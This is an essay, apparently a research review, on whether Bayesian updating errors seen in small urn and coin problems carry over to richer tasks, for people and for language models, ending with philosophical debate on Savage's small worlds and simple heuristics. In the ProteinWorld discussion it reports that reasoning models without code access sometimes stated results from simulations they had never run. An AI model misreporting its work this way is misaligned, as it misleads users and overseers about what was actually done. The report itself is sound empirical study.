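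That correlation is respectable for such a test. But the tests measured skills such as judging probabilities consistently and being willing to abandon a bad investment, and none required people to update on evidence. The result suggests that something about good judgement carries over to everyday life, but it does not show that underreacting to chips drawn from an urn does any harm. It also cannot show that better judgement caused the better outcomes, because the outcomes were self-reported and nobody assigned skills at random.

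Individual errors may also matter less in a group, where averaging can cancel some of them. In the card experiments, every card led some people to overreact and others to underreact. If the correct answer is 64% and one juror says 56% while another says 72%, their average is exactly right. Averaging removes this scatter but leaves any error in the average answer itself. The table shows the errors that remain, because the curve fitted to the card experiment describes average answers. Cancellation works best for evidence of middling strength, where the average error is close to zero.

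Markets might do better than simple averages, because people with more accurate beliefs can profit from the others. In the late 1980s Colin Camerer ran markets in which participants traded assets whose value depended on which urn a sample came from. Prices still showed some of the individual traders' biases, but only weakly, and less so as the traders gained experience. The sports and options data also show, on a larger scale, that markets don't fully remove individual biases.

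### Three explanations

Whether an error should recur elsewhere depends on why people make it. One possible reason is that they misunderstand how chance works. In 1968 Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students how often each possible sample would come from each urn. For samples of five and eight chips, the students thought unlikely samples were much more common than they are. When the experimenters applied Bayes' rule to these estimates, they got almost the same cautious answers the students had given, so the students were following the rule with the wrong likelihoods. Anyone who misunderstands samples in this way should also infer too little from a large medical trial. But this explanation cannot cover everything, because people also underreact to a single chip, and presumably nobody doubts that an urn with 70% red chips yields a red one 70% of the time.

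Noisy calculation can explain errors after a single chip, because people may know how often an urn yields red and still be unsure what one red chip implies. It also predicts the overreaction to cards that provide weak evidence, the improvement with practice and the basketball results. It should apply wherever people can tell the direction of the evidence more easily than its strength. It explains less well why replacing a witness with an intercom should remove base-rate neglect, since the calculation is the same.

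A more charitable view is that people bring sensible habits into an unfamiliar setting. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy argued in 1973 that real pieces of evidence, unlike draws from an urn, are seldom independent. Three newspapers may repeat one report, and a patient's symptoms tend to occur together. Someone used to such evidence would rightly give each new item less weight, and would look too cautious only when an experimenter supplied independent draws. If this is correct, people carry their caution from everyday life into the laboratory, where it becomes an error.

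Benjamin finds this explanation hard to accept as a general account. Nobody has established what the typical process in everyday life looks like, and defenders of human judgement have made opposite assumptions about it to explain different errors. Winkler and Murphy's explanation requires runs of similar events to be common, whereas the gambler's fallacy would make sense only if runs tended to end. Most people also make mistakes about coins despite having plenty of experience with them. The argument is more plausible for a particular trade. A researcher could measure how far the pieces of evidence in insurance claims, for example, depend on one another, and then check whether experienced assessors discount them by about the right amount.

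## Do language models' errors on small updating tasks recur in richer ones?

To find out whether an error carries over from urn problems to medical ones, researchers usually have to compare different people who took different tests. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, allow a better comparison because researchers can give the same model both a coin problem with a known answer and a patient's request for advice. They can also start the model afresh for each question, read off the probability it assigns to each possible answer, and retrain it on the small problem to see whether its performance on the large one changes. The main drawback is that the model's training text may have included a famous problem and its solution, so the best tests use newly invented problems.

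### Consistent or correct?

A model's credences can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Suppose a model gives two diseases even odds and treats a rash as three times as probable under the first as under the second. If it is then told that the patient has a rash and raises its credence in the first disease to 0.75, its credences are consistent. But if medical records show that a rash is ten times as probable under the first disease, the correct credence is 0.91. Some experiments test only for consistency, and others compare the model's credences with a correct posterior obtained independently of the model.

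In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested five families of models, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each piece of evidence, they calculated the likelihood ratio from the model's own probabilities and checked whether its log odds changed as Bayes' theorem requires. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between expected and actual changes ranged from 0.48 in the smallest model to 0.74 in the largest ones.

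However, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always changed its log odds by a tenth of the right amount would still have a correlation of 1. Every model updated too little. The largest model changed its log odds by about 48% of what its own likelihoods required, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 9 multiplied them by about 3. This resembles people's underreaction to chips drawn from an urn, but it may be partly a measurement artefact. The shortfall was greater when the sentence describing the evidence was improbable. A model's probability for an exact sentence depends on its wording as well as its content, and that noise would make even a perfect updater appear to update too little.

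How consistent the probabilities are also depends on how researchers collect them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about related future events, such as whether a film's rating would pass one threshold or a higher one. When each question came in a separate conversation, a bettor could usually have exploited the answers for a sure profit. When all the questions came in one conversation, a sure profit was possible in only 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma 4. These models can apparently keep their probabilities consistent when their earlier answers are in the same conversation. Imran and colleagues used a new conversation for every probability, so some of the inconsistency they found might disappear if they asked all their questions in one conversation.

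### Tossing coins

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with a known correct answer. The researchers gave small open models sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and recorded the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads before it had seen any flips. When the text first stated how often the coin landed heads, models not trained to follow instructions mostly ignored this and still put 60% to 80% on heads. They responded better to examples. Their predictions improved clearly after three flips, but even after a hundred they did not fully match how often the coin landed heads.

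Gupta and colleagues' measurements only partly support their conclusion that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the models' error comes from bad priors. In one experiment, they showed each model 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the last 50 from a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. The models' estimates fitted the ordinary Bayes' rule less well than a modified one in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor below 1. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the version trained to follow instructions.

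With a factor of 0.47, the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined. After a long run of heads, a single tail would cut the estimated chance of heads from nearly 100% to 47%. Some forgetting is sensible if a coin may change, as this one did, but not this much if the coin changes only once in a hundred flips.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 100 coin flips shown one at a time. The smaller models often kept their estimates too close to one half. The larger ones distinguished the coins better but often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the correct figure was much less extreme.

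Part of this excess may come from the prompt, which asked the model to predict the next flip. Samanta and colleagues treated the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate of how often the coin lands heads. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering "heads" gives the most correct predictions, so a model with an accurate estimate could still give that answer a probability near 1. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out a related problem in measuring updates. If a model already reports a probability of 100%, further supporting evidence can't raise it, so nobody can tell whether the evidence had any influence.

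Newer models have replaced all of those in these coin experiments, and none of them wrote out any reasoning before it answered.

### Networks trained only to update

The coin results could mean that this type of network cannot apply Bayes' rule precisely, or only that ordinary text doesn't teach it to. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra trained small networks from scratch on tasks with exact answers. In an elimination task, a hidden rule gives each of 20 symbols a partner from the same 20, using each partner once, and the network sees the pairs one by one. After 15 pairs, five partners remain, and each should get a probability of 0.2 as the next symbol's partner. There are over two billion billion possible rules, too many for the network to memorise.

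In a recall task, the network sees a list of pairs and must then supply the partner of a given item. A tracking task is like following someone through a five-room house by sound. The person moves at random, each room makes some sounds more likely than others, and the network must keep updating its credences about where the person is.

The table compares transformers, the networks behind most language models, with LSTMs and Mamba. LSTMs, an older design, compress all earlier input into a memory of fixed size. Mamba, which is newer, also keeps a running memory but updates it more selectively.

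| Network | Error in elimination (bits) | Error in tracking (bits) | Correct answers in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |

The LSTM was about as good as the transformer at elimination but failed at tracking and recall. So success on one small updating task is not good evidence of success even on another small one. Agarwal and his colleagues explain that elimination needs only a list of the symbols already used. In tracking, the network also has to shift its credences as the hidden state changes, and in recall it has to search what it has read.

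Even within one task, a test on short sequences can miss a weakness that appears on longer ones. The researchers tuned a transformer for tracking and trained it on sequences of 20 steps. Its error was less than 0.0001 bits at that length and only 0.03 bits at 50 steps. They then trained a variant whose last two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier input. The variant's error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but reached 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, complete uncertainty among five rooms is 2.32 bits.

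These findings should stay relevant longer than the coin results because they concern what a type of network can learn, not what one company's model happened to learn. They show that a transformer trained only to apply Bayes' rule can do so almost exactly, but not that a model trained on ordinary text does. Even specialised training has limits. Relabelling the hidden states in the tracking task barely changed the transformer's error, but in the separate study by Dalal, Misra and Parekh, a small transformer trained to recognise rotations made much larger errors when the researchers relabelled the symbols for every sequence.

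### Reasoning and running code

Filbry and colleagues tested models that can reason in writing before they answer. They invented a game called ProteinWorld, in which the model must work out which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. It receives the prior, the distribution of the hidden attributes in each class, and the probability of every possible result in six kinds of experiment. It then chooses an experiment, learns the result and states its new credences, and repeats this up to six times. An exact Bayesian program plays the same game.

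Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below the program's. The newer ones often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little credence. Three of the five had a reasoning mode. When Filbry and colleagues switched it on, those models came very close to the correct credences, however many experiments they had run. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

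In a harder version of the game, no formula gives the answer, so a player has to estimate it by simulation. Models that could reason but not run code identified the need for simulation, then sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had access to Python, it wrote a real simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

This is strong evidence that models can fix their own calculation errors. But ProteinWorld supplies every prior and likelihood, as an urn problem does, so only the calculation is hard. Filbry and colleagues conclude that current models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific discovery. That conclusion goes beyond this evidence, because scientists usually have to estimate the likelihoods too.

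Their other test, the game of Twenty Questions, is somewhat closer to research. The model can ask any yes-or-no question about any animal, and must judge for itself how probable each answer is for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, but even the best model stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for only about ten questions. The test also doesn't measure whether those judgements were right.

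### Films, patients and quarrels

Samanta and colleagues gave their seven models three richer tasks as well as the coins. In one, a model sees how an unknown viewer rated up to 50 films, with the titles hidden. It has to work out which of four types the viewer belongs to and predict their rating of one more film. The table shows how far the smallest and largest models in each family were from the Bayesian answers. A score of 0 means exact agreement, and 100 means that all the probability is in the wrong place.

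| Model | Distance for the type of viewer | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer, but their probabilities for the rating were further from the correct ones. Some gap was unavoidable, because the models had only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. That does not explain why the gap grew with model size. As with the coins, a larger model may have put most of its probability on its best guess. But a researcher who tested only how well the models identified the viewer would have expected the larger ones to forecast better, and by this measure they did worse.

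The medical task is more open-ended. A simulated patient describes symptoms over several messages, and the model sorts the case into one of four levels: emergency, urgent, observation or routine. Its answer can be compared with the correct label for each case, but not with an exact posterior. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models misclassified between 54% and 95% of urgent cases, often as emergencies.

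Samanta and colleagues see the same overshooting here as with the coins. Caution could explain some of it, because an unnecessary trip to hospital is usually a smaller mistake than a missed emergency, but it cannot explain why the larger models also moved patients who needed observation down to routine care. The overshooting may well have carried over, but without a known posterior nobody can be sure that the cause is the same.

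Some simulated patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down, so the models, like Ada and Ben, had reason to doubt their source. The strongest models identified the patient's style fairly well, giving the right one of four styles a probability of about 0.8, but their errors about urgency barely fell as patients reported more symptoms. Several models did better when the researchers wrote the model's own conclusion about the patient's style into the question, which suggests that these models had the relevant information but did not use it unprompted.

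In the third task, the models judged who was at fault in quarrels that people had described on Reddit. The models gave a lower probability that the storyteller was at fault after talking with the storyteller than after reading the same facts without a conversation. This made them less accurate when the storyteller was to blame and more accurate when the storyteller was not, so for most models the average error hardly changed. The coin task could not have revealed this bias, because it involves no person whose side a model could take.

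### Long games and forecasts

The direction of an error, too much updating or too little, does not reliably carry over either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was among those that updated too much on the coin task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied a Llama model of the same size in repeated games against an opponent, and inferred its beliefs from its internal activity. That model updated about the right amount in early rounds but too little in later ones. The two studies measured beliefs differently, so they may not conflict, but the first result gave no basis for predicting the second.

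Forecasting is even harder to judge because the correct probability of a political or economic event is unknown. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded how two forecasting agents, language models that search for information in many steps, revised their probabilities as they worked. For one agent, the average Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.200 to 0.160 on 229 questions from a standard set called ForecastBench, and from 0.177 to 0.147 on 126 questions of another kind. Most of the improvement came before the last quarter of the research. Some useful revisions came from checking whether a piece of evidence was relevant to the question as its rules defined it, which no urn problem requires.

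These scores show that the research helped, but not whether each revision was the right size. An agent that revised its credences by half as much as it should after every discovery would still improve. The test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to betting markets could reveal this error, because it requires only the series of credences.

A developer could also apply Bayes' rule outside the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which the model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the new evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. The arithmetic is then correct, but the model still has to judge the likelihoods. It also has to notice when two news stories come from the same source because, as the paper warns, simply multiplying the likelihoods counts evidence more than once when the items depend on one another.

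### Retraining on a small task

If practice on a small problem improves performance on a larger one, the two probably share a skill. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) looked for such a skill with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's tastes are represented by four weights, with at most 625 possible combinations. In each of five rounds, the model recommends a flight and then receives the user's actual choice.

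*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes training language models to copy the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model, including its mistakes. After one round, even the optimal model often recommends the wrong flight because it has little information about the user. The language models learn from these predictions what the evidence so far supports, whereas the user's actual choices also depend on tastes that nobody could yet have inferred.

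*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* compared the two kinds of training on Gemma 2 9B. The model trained on Bayesian answers agreed with the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, and the one trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is close to chance.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Polina Tsvilodub, Andreas Waldis and their colleagues inserted into them the pattern of activity typical of a particular preference, such as a strong preference for cheap flights. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations correctly changed or stayed the same 77% of the time, averaged across the two cases. The other model scored 52%, hardly better than chance.

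The researchers also decoded each model's beliefs about the user and had an ordinary program choose the best flight from them. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the ideal from 84% to 86%, so nearly all its remaining errors came from its beliefs. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it held useful information that it was not acting on. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that a correct posterior does not show that a learner can use what it represents. The other model is an example of this gap between having information and using it.

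Tsvilodub and colleagues probably overgeneralize when they say that training on true answers cannot give a model usable Bayesian beliefs in this way. In theory, a network trained to predict true outcomes with unlimited data learns exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, and the small transformers in the elimination task learned from true outcomes alone. The Bayesian answers may simply be less noisy, so a model needs fewer of them.

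Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) note in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* that Qiu and colleagues trained on flight recommendations and reported improvements in new recommendation and shopping domains. This is the best evidence here that practice on a small updating problem carries over. But the new domains still involve inferring someone's tastes from their choices, so they are a weaker test than a problem with a different structure would be.

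Li and colleagues tested the harder kind of transfer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy both the questions and the written beliefs of a Bayesian teacher, which selects the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The three puzzles involved working out the wiring of some logic circuits, a user's taste in films, and a secret word. After training, the model's success rate on the circuit puzzle rose from 0% to 93%, and its average number of guesses on the word puzzle fell from 32 to 3.4.

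Li and colleagues then trained models on two of the puzzles and tested them on the third. In all three combinations, the trained models succeeded about as often as the untrained model. They had learned procedures for particular puzzles rather than a general method of asking informative questions. The study trained only one small model, once in each condition, so a larger model or a wider range of puzzles might give a different result. The finding is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' if training carries over to new subjects with the same structure but not to new structures.

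One of the remaining errors also occurs in misspecified models. In about 2% of word games, the trained model wrongly removed the secret word from its list of candidates, then repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of attempts. The Bayesian teacher never makes that mistake, so its examples could not show the model how to recover.

### Choosing what to observe

In most of the small tasks, the experimenter decides what evidence the reasoner sees. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates drawing conclusions from choosing what to observe. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the other three are equally likely to show either colour. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, with some buttons temporarily blocked, and then says which one is the odd one out.

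A red light multiplies the odds on the pressed button by 1.8, and a green light divides them by 5. One press moves a button from 25% to either 37.5% or about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the most probable available button. A player who does this and then names the most probable button wins 67.8% of games.

The human players won about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have won with the evidence each player had collected. The gap between this figure and the player's own success rate measures errors of inference, while the gap between this figure and 67.8% measures what the player lost by pressing the wrong buttons.

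Across the eight models tested at both low and high levels of reasoning, more reasoning cut the losses from inference by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from choosing buttons by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose its evidence less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. Lack of effort does not seem to be the reason, since one model that the researchers examined wrote more when choosing buttons than when giving its final answer.

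People's good results in the game are consistent with the errors they make with urns. Someone who underweights every light by the same proportion will still rank the buttons correctly, and the final answer depends only on which button ranks first. The game can therefore detect forgetting or miscounting, but not uniform underreaction. A model that matches people here could likewise state credences that are far too cautious.

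GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini have newer successors, so the finding that people choose evidence better than every model may no longer hold. Separating the skill of choosing evidence from that of reasoning from it still matters for newer models, because a test that supplies all the evidence cannot show whether a model would have looked for it. In Li and colleagues' circuit puzzle, models trained only on a teacher's questions and final answers succeeded 92% of the time if the teacher had asked informative questions and 50% of the time if it had asked random ones. When the teacher used exact instead of approximate inference, the model's success rate fell to 64%. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact teacher's choices among equally good questions were harder to imitate.

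## How far do lessons from small, fully specified problems reach?

Only some of the errors that people and language models make on small problems recur in larger ones. For most errors, nobody has run the experiment that would show whether they recur, so anyone who wants to draw lessons from a problem about a coin or an urn must argue from that problem alone. Some philosophers and economists think such problems test the laws of good reasoning in general, while others think they mainly show how to reason about coins and urns.

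### One counterexample is enough

A single failure, however artificial the case, refutes the claim that a rule works for all reasoning. For example, the fair coin refutes the claim that anyone who follows Bayes' rule and collects enough evidence will end up with sensible beliefs. A reasoner who allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads can become almost certain of one of them, though both are false. Real people consider more than two hypotheses, but the claim is still false because it covers everyone who follows the rule.

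Rich problems also contain simple ones as parts. Suppose an epidemiologist is estimating a hundred quantities. One of them, a, is the share of cases that a certain strain causes, and her model allows only 20% or 80%. Call the evidence about this share x, the other ninety-nine quantities b, and the evidence about them y. If a and x have no connection with b and y, her posterior splits into two factors:

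P(a, b | x, y) = P(a | x) × P(b | y)

The first factor is the coin problem again, so she can become almost certain of a false answer no matter how much she knows about everything else.

Real problems seldom divide into such separate parts, and a mistake about one part can either cause a mistake about another or be exposed by it. Suppose that only this strain causes a rash, that 10% of all patients have one, and that the strain really causes half of all cases. The rash then affects 20% of the people with the strain. But the epidemiologist thinks the strain causes 80% of cases, so she wrongly infers that the rash affects only 12.5% of them. Independent evidence about how often the strain causes a rash could have exposed her original mistake.

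Neither argument shows how often a failure occurs. A failure that arises in 2% of problems and that people notice nine times out of ten spoils one conclusion in 500, while one that arises in 20% of problems and that people notice one time in ten spoils nearly one in five. The same counterexample is compatible with either case. The Zollman effect, for instance, was a counterexample to a claim about every group of sensible researchers, but later work found it only under fairly restrictive conditions.

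A richer reasoner can also check her model and expand it, which the small problem rules out. An epidemiologist who compares her model with the data can see that it fits badly and add other possibilities. This helps her, but it doesn't support the original claim, because checking is not part of Bayes' rule. Someone who defends updating and checking together is making a new claim, and refuting it takes its own counterexamples. For example, if correct models fail a check 5% of the time, one in twenty scientists with a correct model will go looking for a mistake that isn't there.

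A counterexample can refute a universal claim, but it is weak evidence that similar failures will occur in practice. Anyone who uses the fair coin to warn epidemiologists is predicting such failures. A survey of real models could prove them wrong by showing that the models nearly always include something close to the truth, or that their users catch the exceptions.

### Look before you leap

Leonard Savage, whose theory is the usual foundation for Bayesian decision-making, himself had doubts about how far it reaches. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) introduces the theory with the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states of the egg and three acts, there are six outcomes to compare. If the cook also doesn't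 know whether one rotten egg would ruin the omelette, the two states become four. If the cook also considers what to do if the omelette is ruined, "break it into the bowl" becomes "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong", so a chain of decisions becomes a single choice of a plan.

Savage sums up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". At the extreme, looking before leaping would mean choosing a single detailed policy for the rest of one's life. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", because no human being could do it. People therefore have to confine their attention to a small world, in which they can look before they leap. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience.

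Savage ridiculed planning everything at once, but later writers often give this passage a stronger meaning. Binmore reads it as a ban on applying the theory outside small worlds. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that Savage found it ridiculous to apply the theory in ill-defined settings. However, the next examples in the passage are a picnic and a game of chess. Chess is perfectly well defined, but nobody can work through all its positions, so a complete list of possibilities is not enough to make a world small in practice.

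Savage also made a world smaller by ignoring distinctions between states rather than dropping states. "The brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 different states of a dozen eggs, since each of the other eleven may be good or rotten. Such a description is coarse but can still be true. Savage allowed people to leave out states only when they regard them as virtually impossible. The reasoner who considers only a 20% and an 80% coin has simplified in a different and more dangerous way, by leaving out the true state.

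### Where the prior comes from

Binmore has a better argument than the one in the quotation. He starts from the fact that people have hunches about what they would believe in various futures, and these hunches are rarely consistent. Suppose a juror's credence in guilt is 0.6. She feels that a fingerprint match would raise it to 0.9 and a mismatch would lower it to 0.5, and she thinks the two results are equally likely. Her expected credence after the test is then 0.7, which conflicts with her current credence of 0.6, so she has to revise one of her hunches.

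A person facing one yes-or-no test has two possible futures to consider, but with twenty tests she has more than a million. On Binmore's reading of Savage, she arrives at a prior by asking what she would believe in each future and making those hunches consistent. Bayes' rule then merely saves her from memorising the results. If she hasn't considered every future, her prior doesn't contain a considered response to every surprise. When something happens that she hadn't thought through, it may be wiser to think again than to update by Bayes' rule.

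Binmore compares Bayesians who ignore this to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth. The angles of a triangle covering one square kilometre add up to 180 degrees plus about a millionth of a degree, so any ordinary measurement would confirm Euclid. But a triangle with corners at the North Pole and at two points on the equator a quarter of the way round the world from each other has three right angles. The comparison is a good warning against inferring too much from success with urns. However, nobody has a formula for how the errors of Bayesian reasoning grow with the size of a problem, whereas surveyors have an exact one for how the error grows with the triangle.

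Binmore has no objection to statisticians who, outside the laboratory, use priors that have worked well in similar problems. For events that a reasoner had never considered, Binmore proposes using a lower and an upper probability. If an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportion, the probability of drawing a white ball lies between 0 and 2/3.

This position would be hard to defend if people who mechanically updated an invented prior in open-ended problems reliably did better than people who stopped to rethink after a surprise. Some experiments already bear on a related question, whether people follow Savage's theory in small worlds. People tend to avoid bets with unknown probabilities, which the theory does not allow, even when the bet is about an urn. Binmore cites several studies that found little of this aversion in small worlds. The important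 step seems to have been removing any suspicion that the experimenter was manipulating the draw. Even then, the theory predicted behaviour reasonably well only when researchers excluded participants who failed a test of consistency.

### Declining to name a probability

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that having no probability can be more rational than inventing one. They imagine a poster for a talk on "Cydophines and Abordites". A passer-by who does not know whether the words refer to enzymes or to points of grammar is asked how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. The passer-by could split the probability evenly between yes and no, which gives one half, or evenly among four possibilities, which gives a quarter: cydophines are a kind of abordite, abordites are a kind of cydophine, the two never overlap,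 or they are logically unrelated. Nothing in the passer-by's evidence favours one division over the other.

The three economists also describe a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the probability that it is. Suppose an attack would be the better choice only if the probability exceeds 50%. A government that picks 90% will go to war and one that picks 20% will not, although neither figure is better supported than the other. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to base such an important decision on a number chosen only to satisfy Savage's axioms.

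The alternatives they suggest are to keep to a default, such as peace, or to choose the act with the least bad worst case. Neither is perfectly rational. Keeping to a default favours whatever happens to be the status quo, and worst-case reasoning conflicts with Savage's "sure-thing principle". Under this principle, if two bets pay the same whenever a yellow ball comes up, the size of that payment should not affect which bet a person prefers.

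In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think the chance of blue is below one third. They would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests they think it is above one third. No single probability of blue fits both choices, but each choice makes sense for someone who wants to know the odds, since exactly 30 balls are red and exactly 60 are not.

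Gilboa and colleagues hold that rational beliefs must be well grounded as well as consistent. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless could satisfy every axiom and stay certain for life. When the two requirements conflict, there may be no perfectly rational choice, just as there may be no perfectly moral one when a rule of charity conflicts with a rule of equal treatment.

On the other side, Savage's axioms look hard to reject. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes his result as powerful because anyone who accepts the axioms ought to act as if they held one definite set of probabilities, whatever their philosophical outlook. The alternatives also need numbers that may be just as arbitrary. Suppose a virus will kill between 10 and 100 babies, and a vaccine against it will kill between 1 and 90. Worst-case reasoning favours the vaccine,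 but it would favour doing without if the vaccine's upper estimate were 110 instead of 90. That estimate may have no better support than a single probability would.

A Bayesian can meet part of the complaint by reporting that war is the better choice only if the probability is above 50%, without claiming to know the true figure. But that doesn't settle whether to go to war. The complaint would be much weaker if seemingly arbitrary probabilities turned out to be accurate. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that anyone can say how likely it is that a Democrat will be the American president in six years. If forecasters made many such long-range estimates, and the events they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time, the estimates would contain information.

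*From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) raises a related doubt about statistics with very many unknowns. Suppose each person in one half of the population has a 3% chance of being surveyed, and 60% of that half support a policy. Each person in the other half has a 1% chance, and 40% of that half support it. True support is 50%, but a large survey will find about 55%, because it over-represents supporters. Weighting each answer by one over that person's chance of selection corrects the estimate to 50%. A Bayesian who believes that these chances are unrelated to people's opinions sees no need for the weights, and will stay at 55% however large the survey is. A prior that allowed for the connection would fix this, but when thousands of connections are possible, someone has to think of the right one. The paper concludes that the weighted estimate can be the rational choice in such problems, and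 that Savage's argument does not show otherwise.

### Simple rules for large worlds

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that in a large world simple rules of thumb can beat models designed to find the best answer. One such rule, take-the-best, checks clues in order of reliability and chooses between two options using the first clue that distinguishes them. To guess which of two German cities is larger, someone might first ask whether either is the capital and, if neither is, whether either has a team in the top football league.

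Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule in 1999 on twenty sets of real data, such as city populations and school drop-out rates. They compared it with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. They fitted each method to half the data and used it to predict the other half.

| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
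|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old data better but predicted the new data worse. It had to estimate a weight for every clue from a small sample, so the weights partly reflected coincidences in that sample.

These results don't conflict with Bayesian inference. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *When Error is High, Simplify* that Bayesian analysis favours a simple curve over a complex one when the data are noisy, because a complex curve mostly fits the noise. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this reply precise in 2018 by proving that take-the-best and a similar rule are limits of Bayesian inference as the prior becomes infinitely strong, while ordinary regression corresponds to a very weak prior. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme.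 On this account, the simple rule did well because it gave less weight to unreliable information, and it would have done better still if it had not ignored any of it.

I think this Bayesian reply answers the 1999 results well, but not everything Gigerenzer claims. Someone has to choose the strength of the prior, and a strength that suits past data may not suit a world that has changed. The twenty datasets do not test that, because each came with a complete list of objects and clues. They were closer to small worlds with uncertain weights than to large ones. A fair test would fix the priors and the simple rules in advance and apply both to problems where the conditions later shift. The result would count against Gigerenzer's claim about large worlds if the priors still predicted better, and against the Bayesian reply if the simple rules did.

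Simple rules may also be harder to use than they look. A person would have to examine 3,403 pairs of cities for every clue to rank nine clues about 83 cities by how often each one points to the larger city. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that the mechanisms in several models of this kind are too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or not. If so, these models describe people only as if they followed the rule, which is also how economists usually defend models of perfect optimisers.

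Hanson also applies the point about noise to the dispute over Bayesian standards. People's detailed intuitions about which beliefs are reasonable in particular situations sometimes conflict with the simple standard. We should trust the standard if the intuitions contain a lot of error, much as we should draw a straight line through very scattered points, and trust the intuitions if they contain little. Hanson suggests estimating the error by checking how well some of our judgements predict the others, which would make part of the philosophical dispute empirical.

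### Which assumptions are demands?

Small models of reasoning contain many false assumptions about people, and philosophers disagree about which of these assumptions people ought to live up to. Mark Colyvan argues that many supposed norms of rationality are only idealisations that simplify the theorist's work, like a physicist's assumption that a fluid cannot be compressed. If he is right, people are not at fault for failing to meet them.

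Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, build on this with the standard theory of choice under risk. The theory assumes transitivity, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who instead prefers C to A, and will pay a cent for each improvement, can swap C for B, B for A and A for C, and end up with C again, three cents poorer. That looks like a good reason to have transitive preferences. The theory also assumes completeness, meaning that a person can rank any two options or judge them equally good. But a person who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine doesn't seem to be making a mistake. Completeness is in the model mainly for mathematical convenience, so people may not be rationally required to follow a conclusion that depends on it.

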